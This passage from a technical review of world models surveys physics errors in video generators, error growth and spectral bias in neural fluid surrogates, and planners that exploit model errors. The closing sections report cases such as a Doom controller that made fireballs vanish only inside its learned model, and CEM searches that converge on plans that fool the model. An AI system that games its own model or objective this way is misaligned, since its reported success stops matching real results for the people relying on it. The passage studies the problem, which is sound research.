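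Neither benchmark tests whether a model responds correctly to actions. In *ACWM-Phys*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a separate video model from scratch for each of eight simulated tasks, then changed one aspect of the scene. The errors below are mean squared differences over moving pixels, multiplied by 1,000.

| Task | What changed | Error, familiar range | Error, changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
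| Pushing cubes | number of cubes | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| Stacking cubes | target position | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| Pushing a rope | rope length | 2.6 | 12.9 |
| Moving a cloth | cloth size | 63.7 | 93.7 |
| Pushing sand | amount of sand | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Pouring water | water level | 11.8 | 14.2 |
| Seven-joint robot arm | workspace | 13.5 | 53.8 |
| Two-link arm | target region | 5.6 | 8.9 |

The error grew about fivefold for the rope and fourfold for the robot arm, but hardly at all for water, and it fell for cubes. Xue and colleagues attribute the pattern more to each task's complexity than to its branch of physics. Knowing that a scene is new is therefore not enough to predict the size of the error.

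### Slow falls and attempts to correct them

Gao and colleagues' scoring discards the sign of most measured errors, so a ball that falls too fast can score the same as one that falls too slowly. In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) found that balls fell too slowly in most of the models they tested, as if under the gravity of the Moon (1.6 m/s²) or Mars (3.7 m/s²) instead of the Earth's (9.81 m/s²). A fall from height h takes √(2h/g), so these falls would last about 2.5 or 1.6 times as long as they should.

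Uniform slow motion could explain that error but not a second one. Two balls dropped from different heights should fall equal distances in equal times at any playback speed, but the higher ball lagged behind. Fine-tuning one model on 100 examples brought the higher ball to its correct position and made the falls more like those on Earth.

Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, build a physical rule into the training. Their software estimates the velocity v in each frame of a generated video and penalises the square of

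vₜ₊₁ − 2vₜ + vₜ₋₁,

which is zero when acceleration is constant. An object that vanishes has no velocity and satisfies the rule perfectly, so a generator can lower the penalty by making objects disappear. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty for differences in appearance from a simulated video. They report more plausible motion for falls, throws and slides, including at heights, speeds and levels of friction outside the training range. Anyone could have foreseen the vanishing objects from the formula. The same formula shows that the first penalty cannot correct slow falls by itself, because the Moon's gravity is constant too.

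Extra training can also fix one failure while introducing another. VBVR-Wan2.2 is a version of Wan 2.2 with further training on reasoning tasks. In Gao and colleagues' tests, its score on light reflection rose from the original's zero to 95.8, but its score on the decreasing height of a bouncing ball fell from 85.7 to zero. Its overall score rose by about two points.

### Pretrained models that go beyond their examples

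The strongest evidence against nearest-case copying comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*. They froze the weights of six pretrained video generators and trained small added modules on 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a shaking ceiling, using a loss that contained no physical rule.

A pendulum's period grows slightly with the angle θ₀ of its swing:

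T ≈ T₀(1 + θ₀²/16), with θ₀ in radians.

The lamp's period grows by 7.1 per cent as its swing widens from 10 to 60 degrees. This nonlinear effect accounted for only 0.74 per cent of the swing's squared displacement in training. Even so, five of the six models reproduced the longer period when given two seconds of earlier motion. All six reproduced resonance, the large swing that occurs when the lamp is shaken at its natural frequency.

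Li, Wang and colleagues also tested directly whether the models copied training cases. The training lamps had effective lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and the test included lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. A model that copied the nearest case would give them the periods of the shortest and longest training lamps. Wan, HunyuanVideo and Helios instead produced periods outside the training range in every test, shorter for the 0.70-metre lamp and longer for the 1.76-metre lamp. Cosmos did so in at least 33 of 36 tests.

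Two networks trained from scratch on the same clips had about half of Wan's error on ordinary validation cases, but they went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests. Given a scene with three lamps, they merged the lamps into a single central one, as in every training clip. Kang and colleagues' models were also trained from scratch, so pretraining may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

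Pretrained models may still use shortcuts. The new lengths lie only 14 to 17 per cent outside the range, and the original training videos may have included swinging objects of many sizes. An observer who doesn't know what those videos contain cannot tell which example is closest to a new case, and so cannot predict an error by assuming that the model copies that example.

The small set of lamp clips still left a recognisable bias. Every clip showed the support in the centre of the frame, and when the researchers moved it 750 millimetres to one side, four of the six models shifted it back towards the centre, by medians of 75 to 288 millimetres. Someone who knew only the layout of the clips could have predicted the direction of this error. But Wan and Kandinsky followed the shift correctly, as did HunyuanVideo once the researchers changed how it received the video of the support.

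A model can also reproduce a law but start from the wrong state. When HunyuanVideo was given a single image of a lamp released from 60 degrees, the lamp stayed frozen in mid-air, but it swung correctly when the model was given two seconds of earlier motion. Only Wan reproduced the longer period from a single image, and it did so in three of four sets of runs. Many benchmark tasks supply just one image, so some of their low scores may occur because models fail to infer the starting state.

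*The Flip Test* (2026) examines that ability with pairs of nearly identical images that should lead to opposite outcomes. A model that guessed independently between the two outcomes would get both images right in 25 per cent of pairs. All 11 models tested did worse than that on the simulated pairs, and larger, newer or more specialised models did little better than the others. Cosmos3-Super, built for robotics and similar uses, scored 13.7 per cent, and the general-purpose Wan 2.2 scored 14.0. A model that predicted the same outcome for both images would never get both right, so scores below chance suggest that the models often fail to distinguish the two starting states. If so, we can expect an error on one image in most pairs, but we can predict which image only if we know which outcome the model favours.

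## Fine scales and repeated steps in fluid simulation

Engineers know the laws that a fluid obeys, so they can compute what a world model of the fluid should have predicted and measure its error at every scale and after every step. A conventional solver divides the fluid into grid cells and stores quantities such as velocity for each one. It uses the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how momentum moves through a fluid, to compute the values a moment later. A neural surrogate learns such steps from the solver's output and simulates a flow by rollout, using each prediction as the input for the next.

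### How errors compound

Let Φ be the true one-step map and F the surrogate. Write uₙ for the true state after n steps and ûₙ for the predicted one. Adding and subtracting F(uₙ) splits the next error into two parts:

ûₙ₊₁ − uₙ₊₁ = [F(ûₙ) − F(uₙ)] + [F(uₙ) − Φ(uₙ)].

The first bracket is the old error carried forward. The second is a fresh error, which the surrogate would make even from the correct state. Suppose that the surrogate never enlarges the difference between two states by more than a factor L, and that the fresh error never exceeds ε. The size of the error then satisfies eₙ₊₁ ≤ Leₙ + ε, and after m steps from a correct start

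eₘ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵐ⁻¹).

The sum equals m if L = 1 and (Lᵐ − 1)/(L − 1) otherwise. *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families* (Shikhman, 2026) and *Autoregression-Free Neural Operators for Time-Dependent PDEs* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) both prove versions of this bound.

With a fresh error of 0.1 per cent of the flow's typical speed at each step, the bound after 100 steps is 1 per cent for L = 0.9, 10 per cent for L = 1 and 261 per cent for L = 1.05. Halving the fresh error, which is all that ordinary training measures, would halve each of these figures, but lowering L from 1.05 to 1.03 would cut the last one to 61 per cent.

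The bound limits the size of the error but doesn't give its direction. The new errors added at each step may also partly cancel. Engineers can't always keep L below 1, because the true map of a chaotic flow enlarges small differences, and an accurate surrogate has to do the same.

The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the present one, gives a sharper forecast. Its largest eigenvalue shows roughly how much a small error grows at each step. Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, computed this eigenvalue for 29 surrogates of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic test problem in one dimension. Surrogates that output the next state directly had eigenvalues well above 1, and their rollouts diverged quickly. Surrogates that estimated the rate of change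 and added it up over a short time step had eigenvalues close to 1. Their error should therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps while it stays small, so an engineer can estimate the error early in a rollout from the error of a single step.

The rollout is stable because the surrogate has not learned how the finest ripples behave. In the true equation, these ripples change extremely fast, but the rate of change the surrogate learned was about a million times smaller.

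### Spectral bias

Any pattern on a grid is a sum of waves, and the wavenumber k is the number of times a wave repeats across the domain. Neural networks tend to learn waves with low k first, a tendency called spectral bias. Duraisamy explains it with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output for another. The kernel has an eigenvalue λₖ for each wave, and the error in that wave shrinks at a rate proportional to λₖ. For networks with smooth activation functions, λₖ falls roughly as 1/k², so the training time needed to learn a wave to a given accuracy grows roughly as k².

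To test this, Duraisamy trained a small network on

f(x) = sin 2πx + sin 6πx + sin 14πx + sin 30πx.

The four waves have wavenumbers 1, 3, 7 and 15 and equal amplitudes, so they have equal weight in the loss. The finest still took 158 times as many iterations as the coarsest. The inverse-square rule predicts a ratio of 15², or 225, which is the right order of magnitude but too high.

The rule predicts which scales will be affected. After t iterations, the network has learned waves up to a wavenumber proportional to √t, so resolving scales ten times finer takes a hundred times as much training. In a turbulent flow whose largest eddies are 10,000 times the size of its smallest, the smallest would take 100 million times as long to learn as the largest. According to Duraisamy, widening the network does not change how fast the eigenvalues fall, and more data can't provide a training signal where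 the eigenvalue is practically zero.

A surrogate can lack these scales and still have a low average error. If it leaves out a wave with 1 per cent of the main wave's amplitude and 50 times its wavenumber, the lost variance is only 0.01 per cent of the main wave's, but the lost squared gradient is 25 per cent of the main wave's. This is because differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude by its wavenumber. Friction and the mixing of fuel with air depend on such gradients.

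Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026) dispute part of this account in *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*. Duraisamy's test network maps a position to a single value, whereas a surrogate maps one whole field to another. Ainslie and colleagues trained five surrogates on a one-dimensional version of Poisson's equation, which gives, for example, the steady temperature that a pattern of heat sources produces. In the ordinary fully connected networks, the absolute error was nearly the same at almost all wavenumbers. The relative error still rose with wavenumber, but only because the true solution weakens at fine scales and eventually becomes smaller than the absolute error.

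With the smooth inputs in that study, the solution's amplitude falls roughly as 1/k⁴. If the coarsest wave has amplitude 1 and the floor is at 0.001, errors dominate the output from the sixth wave onwards. A floor ten times lower would move that point only to the tenth wave.

A floor can't explain Duraisamy's result, since all four waves were equally strong. The two mechanisms seem to apply to different designs. In the Poisson study, surrogates that operate directly on waves did have a separate learning rate for each wave, as the older account requires. Under both accounts, the largest relative errors should be in the finest and weakest parts of the solution. The floor also makes the direction of those errors predictable, because the surrogate produces too much fine detail wherever the true solution lies below the floor.

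Duraisamy found such an excess in rollouts of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. The surrogate was a Fourier neural operator (FNO), a network that splits its input into waves and applies learned weights to the coarser ones. Over three rollouts, the average error in energy was between 7 and 53 per cent for wavenumbers up to 15. From wavenumber 64 upwards, the surrogate had tens or hundreds of millions of times too much energy. The ratio is so large because the true solution has almost no energy there. The total error also grew a few times faster than the equation's chaos would explain.

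In strong turbulence, the error may well have the opposite sign. As with weather forecasts, training on squared error makes a coarse surrogate's output too smooth. Predicting the sign therefore requires knowing how strong the true fine scales are, as well as how well the network learned them.

### Problems with little fine detail

Leaving out fine scales matters less when the solution contains little fine detail. Solving Poisson's equation divides each wave in the input by a number proportional to k², where k is the wavenumber, so the output is smoother than the input. Diffusion multiplies each wave by e^(−νk²t), where ν is the strength of the diffusion and t is the elapsed time, so fine waves soon become negligible. A flow that starts out smooth stays smooth for a while, because energy takes time to reach the small scales.

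Duraisamy counts medium-range weather among the favourable cases. The ERA5 data have a grid spacing of about 25 kilometres and contain none of the smaller eddies, so a network trained and scored on them isn't penalised for omitting those eddies. Small errors in the atmosphere double every two or three days, so a ten-day forecast spans three to five doublings, which would enlarge an error 8 to 32 times. The usual scores also weight large-scale patterns most heavily.

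Engines that burn fuel in a rotating detonation wave are close to the opposite extreme from weather. Their fastest chemical reactions take tens of nanoseconds, and Duraisamy estimates that a practical operating period lasts 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as a small error takes to grow appreciably. Engineers can't filter out the fast chemistry, because it drives the detonation. Success with weather is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate would work for such an engine.

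### Accuracy under familiar and unfamiliar conditions

Shikhman trained 750 surrogates, 50 for each combination of three architectures and five equations, to test how well they work when conditions change. The architectures were the FNO; DeepONet, which processes the input field and the query location in separate networks; and the convolutional neural operator (CNO), which combines nearby values at several scales. The equations included Black–Scholes, which prices financial options, and the nonlinear Schrödinger equation for waves.

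For each surrogate, Shikhman computed a degradation factor,

D = E_stress / E_base,

where E_base is the error on familiar cases and E_stress is the worst error in a set of harder ones. The table gives averages over 50 surrogates.

| Equation and change | FNO | DeepONet | CNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, different grid resolution | 18.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Poisson, perturbed input | 11.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
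| Black–Scholes, new kinds of payoff | 6.3 | 2.3 | 12.2 |
| Nonlinear Schrödinger, stronger nonlinearity | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Navier–Stokes, lower viscosity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Navier–Stokes, long rollout | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, long rollout | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The FNO had the lowest error on familiar cases for all five equations, but accuracy on those cases did not predict robustness. On Poisson's equation, the FNO degraded most, while the CNO, which had the highest error on familiar cases, hardly degraded at all.

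The factor somewhat exaggerates this reversal because it divides by the baseline error. A surrogate whose error rises from 1 to 18 per cent has a factor of 18, but is still more accurate than one whose error rises from 20 to 21 per cent. A low factor therefore shows that a surrogate's performance is steady. An engineer who needs the most accurate surrogate has to compare the errors themselves.

The FNO's trouble with Poisson's equation also shows that a surrogate can struggle even on smooth problems. Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay prove that, as a linear surrogate trains, the error in its response to each wave shrinks at a rate equal to that wave's variance in the training inputs. In their smooth data, the variance of the kth wave falls as 1/k⁴, so the response to the tenth wave improves 10,000 times more slowly than the response to the first. Such a surrogate does well on smooth inputs but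 predictably does badly on rougher ones. Shikhman similarly suggests, as an interpretation rather than a proof, that smooth baseline cases hide a weakness at fine scales.

In long rollouts on Navier–Stokes, all three architectures had about three times their baseline error, and the differences between them were within the statistical uncertainty. A similar rollout should therefore show about the same increase in error with any of the three. That prediction would be wrong for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, where DeepONet's error fell slightly below its baseline.

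### Predicting errors from the input's frequencies

If the roughness of an input matters so much, an engineer might estimate the error from the input alone. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, attempted this for Poisson's equation on a two-dimensional grid. The exact solution multiplies the i-th wave of the input, with amplitude fᵢ, by 1/λᵢ, where λᵢ is proportional to the square of the wavenumber. Their surrogate multiplies the wave by a learned number h(λᵢ) instead. The squared error in the solution's gradient is then

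Σ λᵢ (1/λᵢ − h(λᵢ))² |fᵢ|².

One factor measures the surrogate's error on each wave, and |fᵢ|² measures how much of that wave the input contains. Dong and Cheng stress that the formula needs no reference solution, but anyone who can evaluate it can also solve the equation, because the exact solution for each wave is fᵢ/λᵢ. For inputs within the range of wavenumbers used in training, the predicted and actual errors had a correlation of 1.000, which follows from the algebra and is not an empirical discovery.

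The test with finer inputs is more informative. The training inputs contained wavenumbers up to 12, and the test inputs contained wavenumbers up to 28. The part of the formula that covers the training range had a correlation of only 0.314 with the error, while the amount of input beyond that range had a correlation of 0.940. An engineer can measure that amount knowing only the surrogate's training range. The average wavenumber of the input inside the range had almost no correlation with the error, between −0.10 and 0.02 in most cases.

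This result supports distrusting a surrogate in proportion to how much of the input lies outside its training range. But Dong and Cheng tested this only on a linear equation that treats every wave separately, and only with a surrogate that does the same. In a turbulent flow, waves exchange energy, so a smooth input can develop fine scales later.

### Tests across Reynolds numbers

The Reynolds number measures how strongly a fluid's inertia outweighs its viscosity, and flows with a higher number contain finer eddies. In *Striding Across Reynolds Numbers*, Shi (2026) trained surrogates on a two-dimensional flow with a Reynolds number of about 1,000 and tested them at 10,000 and 100,000. Each surrogate received ten frames and predicted the next ten by rollout.

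Shi also tested a method that learns no dynamics. It finds the most similar state in a database of the original flow and adds the change that followed that state. The U-Net in the table is a convolutional network with direct connections between its early and late layers at several scales, and the plain network lacks those connections. All figures are relative errors in per cent.

| Method | Reynolds number 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
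|---|---|---|---|
| FNO | 1.1 | 46.7 | 63.1 |
| Plain convolutional network | 1.3 | 48.8 | – |
| U-Net | 3.0 | 34.7 | 58.9 |
| Database search | – | 38.3 | 65.7 |
| Repeating the last frame | – | 61.1 | 64.9 |

The FNO was the most accurate of the three networks in the original flow, but at 10,000 it did worse than the database search. Training the U-Net for 50 passes through the data instead of 10 reduced its error in the original flow from 3.3 to 1.5 per cent but left its error at 10,000 unchanged at 33.9 per cent.

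Shikhman's surrogates, by contrast, lost at most 6 per cent of their accuracy on average when the viscosity fell. They received the viscosity as an input, whereas Shi's had been trained on one viscosity and had no direct signal that it had changed. The viscosity may also have changed by a different amount in the two studies.

Shi tested how much of the database search's error came from drift by having it look up the true state at each step instead of its own prediction. Its error at 10,000 fell from 38.3 to 26.5 per cent, so drift accounted for about 12 points. Part of the remaining error was in a predictable direction, because flows with a higher Reynolds number fluctuate more strongly and the changes that the method borrowed averaged only 41 per cent of the true size. Doubling them lowered the error to 24.3 per cent. Even the best possible rescaling of the FNO's output only reduced its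 error from 46.7 to 46.4 per cent, because its predicted patterns were wrong and not just too weak.

By the tenth step, every method had larger relative errors at large scales than at small ones. Spectral bias alone would suggest the largest relative errors at the finest scales, so it was not enough to predict where the errors would be worst in this test. Errors may have spread from small eddies to large ones during the rollout, or the large-scale motion may itself differ between the two flows.

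### Refinement and other replies to drift

PDE-Refiner, which Lippe and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to reduce the new error at fine scales. As *Zero-Shot Uncertainty Quantification using Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2024) describes it, a network first makes an ordinary prediction of the next state. The method then adds random noise to that prediction, has the network estimate the noise, subtracts the estimate, and repeats these steps several times. Later rounds use weaker noise, which hides only the weak parts of the flow, so the network has to learn those parts to estimate the noise well. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) reports that three refinements per time step made rollouts substantially more stable on several fluid problems.

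The benefit of refinement depends on the flow and the network. Luo (2025), in *PDESpectralRefiner*, tested PDE-Refiner on two-dimensional Navier–Stokes flows of 14 time points. With a U-Net, one refinement reduced the one-step error by 45 per cent but the rollout error by only 9 per cent, and with three refinements the rollout error was only slightly lower than without refinement. With an FNO, three refinements raised the rollout error by 26 per cent. Luo's version, which adjusts the method separately for each frequency, did slightly better than PDE-Refiner with both networks, but the FNO still did worse with it than without refinement.

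Luo found that refinement could remove too much fine detail from these flows, whereas in the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation it usefully removes excess detail. *Lazy Diffusion* (2025) identifies a reason why such models, which learn by removing noise, have difficulty with turbulence. The finest eddies are so weak that a little noise erases them. The network therefore gets almost no usable training signal about them except at the lowest noise levels, which gives this remedy for spectral bias a spectral bias too.

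Other methods try to reduce the error that each step passes to the next. Behroozi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling*, trained surrogates to match the solver's derivatives as well as its output, so that a small change in the input changes the output correctly. They trained one-step surrogates of a turbulent flow on the first 12.5 seconds of each simulation and ran them for 25 seconds. Matching derivatives reduced the FNO's final error from 0.276 to 0.086, with similar reductions for two other architectures. Errors still accumulated, though more slowly, and the method requires a solver that can supply derivatives.

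Zhang, Qin and colleagues compress the flow into a shorter description and run the rollout in that form, decoding only to read off a result. After 100 steps, their errors were 50 to 85 per cent lower than those of the best standard competitor. They call the method "autoregression-free", but each compressed state still depends on the previous prediction. Their error bound has the same kind of recursion, with a growth factor of 1 + ΔtLᵥ, where Δt is the time step and Lᵥ limits how sharply the learned rate of change can vary. The bound therefore implies slower error growth only if this factor is smaller than the L of the surrogate that the method replaces.

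Duraisamy proposes handing the simulation back to the conventional solver at intervals. If a surrogate step takes a thousandth as long as a solver step, alternating 20 surrogate steps with 5 solver steps makes the simulation about five times faster than the solver alone. The solver restores the fine eddies that the surrogate suppressed and may prevent a rollout from breaking down. However, it starts from whatever state the surrogate has reached. If the large eddies are already in the wrong place, a few correct steps won't move them back, and in a chaotic flow the error will keep growing. Correcting their position requires new information about the real flow, which weather centres get from observations.

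## How planners come to exploit model errors

A surrogate model makes the same errors whoever runs it, but a planner changes which errors matter because it picks the actions with the best predicted outcomes. Model exploitation means choosing actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them. It can arise even when the model's errors are entirely random.

### The optimiser's curse

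Suppose that a robot compares ten pushes that are in truth equally good. Its estimate of each push's return contains an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The robot picks the push with the highest estimate. That push is no better than the others, but its estimate is the largest of ten, so it is probably too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, calculated the average excess, which is 0.85σ for three options and 1.54σ for ten. For n options it is

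σ ∫ z · nφ(z)Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The formula gives 2.51σ for 100 options and 3.24σ for 1,000.

Each estimate is unbiased, and before the robot chooses, nobody can tell whether the estimate for a given push is too high or too low. But because the robot selects the push with the highest estimate, the estimate for that push is too high on average. An observer who knows only σ and the number of options can predict by how much.

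Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces these calculations and gives a short proof of the general case. Let vₖ be the true value of option k and uₖ an unbiased estimate of it. If i is the option with the highest estimate and j the one with the highest true value, then

uᵢ − vᵢ ≥ uᵢ − vⱼ ≥ uⱼ − vⱼ.

The first step holds because vⱼ is the highest true value, and the second because uᵢ is the highest estimate. The last term averages zero, so the winner's error averages zero or more. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent.

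The curse is worst when the options have equal true values. When three options have true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, measured in units of σ, the average excess falls from 0.85 at Δ = 0 to 0.54 at Δ = 1 and 0.21 at Δ = 2. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original article. The original gave 0.22 for Δ = 1, so the curse fades more slowly than they first reported.

Correlated errors can weaken or strengthen the curse. For example, two equally good options might each have an estimate that is too high or too low by d, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, the winner's estimate is too high in three cases out of four, and the average excess is d/2. If both errors always have the same sign, the average excess is zero, and if they always have opposite signs, it is d. For normal errors with the same correlation ρ between every pair, the average excess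 is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. The shared part of the error raises or lowers all the estimates together, so it can't affect the choice. If a model overestimates every push by ten points, the planner still picks the same push as it would with a perfect model.

A planner that selects actions by their predicted results also doesn't exploit the error due to lost information, at least in a simple case. If a model predicts the exact conditional mean, which is the average outcome for each input, its errors average zero for every input. They still average zero after a planner has chosen using those predictions alone. The weight hidden in a block makes the result of a push uncertain, but such a planner can't exploit this uncertainty in a single push, provided the people who recorded the training pushes didn't know where the weight was.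 The planner exploits poor fit that varies between actions. Smith and Winkler recommend mixing each estimate with a prior expectation, which moves it towards the conditional mean, but Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from.

Learned models also have larger errors for some actions than for others, and this makes the curse much worse. Suppose that a planner compares 1,000 equally good options, and that the error in its estimates has a standard deviation of 1 for 990 familiar options and 5 for ten unfamiliar ones. The option with the highest estimate is one of the unfamiliar ten about 95 per cent of the time, and its estimate is too high by 7.7 on average, compared with 3.2 if all 1,000 were familiar. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about states, noting that an agent may seek out the small fraction of them where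 an otherwise accurate model makes mistakes. Conversely, large errors do no harm in states that the agent never visits.

### An agent that stopped the fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) describes a well-known early case, using a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The player scores one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved at an average score of 750 over 100 attempts.

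One network compressed each frame of the game into 64 numbers. A second network used those numbers and the player's action to predict a probability distribution for the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Both learned from 10,000 episodes of random play. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside this model and tested it in the real game. A temperature setting controlled how much randomness the model used when it sampled the next frame.

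| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

Someone who trusted the scores in the model would have picked the controller with the worst score in the game. At the two lowest temperatures, controllers survived almost 1,900 steps longer in the model than in the game, where they did no better than random play. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller survived longer in the game than in the model. Ha and Schmidhuber could tell that this setting was best only because they could test the controllers in the real game.

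In the top rows of the table, the model had so little randomness that the monsters never fired, whatever the player did. Almost any policy would have got a nearly perfect score without the search having to find the model's errors, so these rows are not clear examples of exploitation. In Ha and Schmidhuber's first experiments, the controller did exploit the model. It found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing during some episodes, and when a fireball began to form, it moved so that the fireball vanished. These moves worked only in the model. The controller also received the predicting network's internal memory as an input, which gave the search more ways to influence the predictions. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes the agent as optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

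To distinguish exploitation from ordinary inaccuracy, one can check whether the model overrates the planner's chosen actions more than the other actions the planner could have taken. If it overrates them all equally, the model is inaccurate, but the planner has not exploited its errors.

Exploitation also resembles an adversarial attack on an image classifier, in which someone adjusts a picture until the network mislabels it. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) describes planning as an adversarial attack on the agent's own model. In one example, a planner had to raise the output of a simulated chemical reactor from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour. It chose abrupt valve movements that the model predicted would work well, but in the simulator they pushed the pressure above its limit of 300 kilopascals.

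Unlike an attack on a network, a planner's failure can happen in ordinary use, without anyone wanting it. The planner's objective rewards a good predicted result, whether it comes from a good plan or a model error, so the search may find either. But engineers control the search and can shorten it, restrict it or add a check, which they can't do to an outsider's attack.

### The cross-entropy method

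Many planners for visual world models search with the cross-entropy method (CEM), the subject of a widely used introduction by de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*. *DINO-WM* (2024), which introduced a world model of the same name, used it to reach goals specified by an image. The model describes each image by a list of numbers, its latent state, and predicts how actions change that list. The cost of a sequence of actions is

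C = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²,

where ẑ_T is the latent state that the model predicts after the last action and z_g is the latent state of the goal image. With typical settings, the search works as follows.

1. Start with a normal distribution for every action in the sequence.
2. Draw 300 sequences from these distributions.
3. Run each sequence through the model and compute its cost.
4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, called the elites.
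5. Set the mean and spread of each distribution to those of the elites.
6. Repeat from step 2 until there have been 30 iterations, then return the final mean as the plan.

The search evaluates 9,000 sequences, but, as *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) points out, it never scores the mean it returns. The agent can carry out the whole plan, or it can carry out only the first part, look at the new situation and plan again, which engineers call replanning.

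Each iteration repeats the selection that causes the optimiser's curse. A sequence can become an elite because it is good or because the model underestimates its cost, and CEM draws the next 300 sequences from around both kinds of elite. Unlike the robot with its ten fixed pushes, CEM can therefore move step by step towards a region where the model is wrong.

### Longer searches and worse plans

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran the planner as usual but executed its current plan after every iteration, always from the original starting state. Their main test used DINO-WM on 148 problems in Wall, where an agent has to get from one room to another through a door.

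The success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, while the cost of the state the agent actually reached rose from iteration 11 onwards. In one typical failure, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of a wall.

Two other tasks, using a world model called LeWM, showed the same pattern more weakly. Success fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another navigation task. Each drop is fewer than ten problems out of 200. Part of each drop may come from picking the best of 30 iterations afterwards, so the optimiser's curse may also affect the measurement.

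Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidate sequences from single iterations on Wall and compared their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10, the true difference in cost between two candidates was on average 85 per cent as large as the predicted difference. By iteration 20 it was only 44 per cent as large, so most of the apparent advantage of one candidate over another was model error. A likely reason is that earlier iterations had already removed most of the candidates that were really worse, so the remaining ones differed less in true cost.

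Zhang and Li's measurements fit this account. They executed all 300 candidates from the last iteration of a full search in PointMaze, where a ball has to roll through a maze. The candidate with the lowest predicted cost succeeded in 75.7 per cent of episodes, compared with 76.9 per cent for a candidate picked at random. After a much smaller search, the lowest-cost candidate succeeded in 56.2 per cent of episodes and a random one in 34.0 per cent, so the predicted cost still helped to identify better candidates at that stage.

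To compare planners, Tian and colleagues defined the adversarial rate as the share of problems that the final plan fails, counting only problems that the plan from at least one iteration solved. They tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. The second planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), weights its samples by predicted cost instead of keeping a fixed number of elites.

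| Task | Planner and world model | Adversarial rate | Solved problems that the final plan fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
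| PushT | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

The rate overstates how much a longer search hurts performance. It counts a problem as solved if any of the 30 plans solved it, so a planner whose plans switched back and forth between success and failure would also have a high rate. On Wall, CEM solved about 83 problems at its best single iteration and 58 at the end, a net loss of about 25, but the rate counts 64 as lost. Six of the 13 combinations in the table lost at most 8 per cent of the problems they had solved, including two that lost none.

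The Wall failures also had an unusual cause. In the training data, the agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it predicted only half the true change in position for each action. The search exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the model further, success rose to 0.82 and the adversarial rate fell to 5 per cent. Comparing the positions with the images would have been enough to predict where the planner would go wrong. The highest rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to models trained on clean data. But no such data error explains the lower rate on Cube or the high rate on Reacher, where the planner controls the joints of an arm.

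### Why the bad plans are hard to detect

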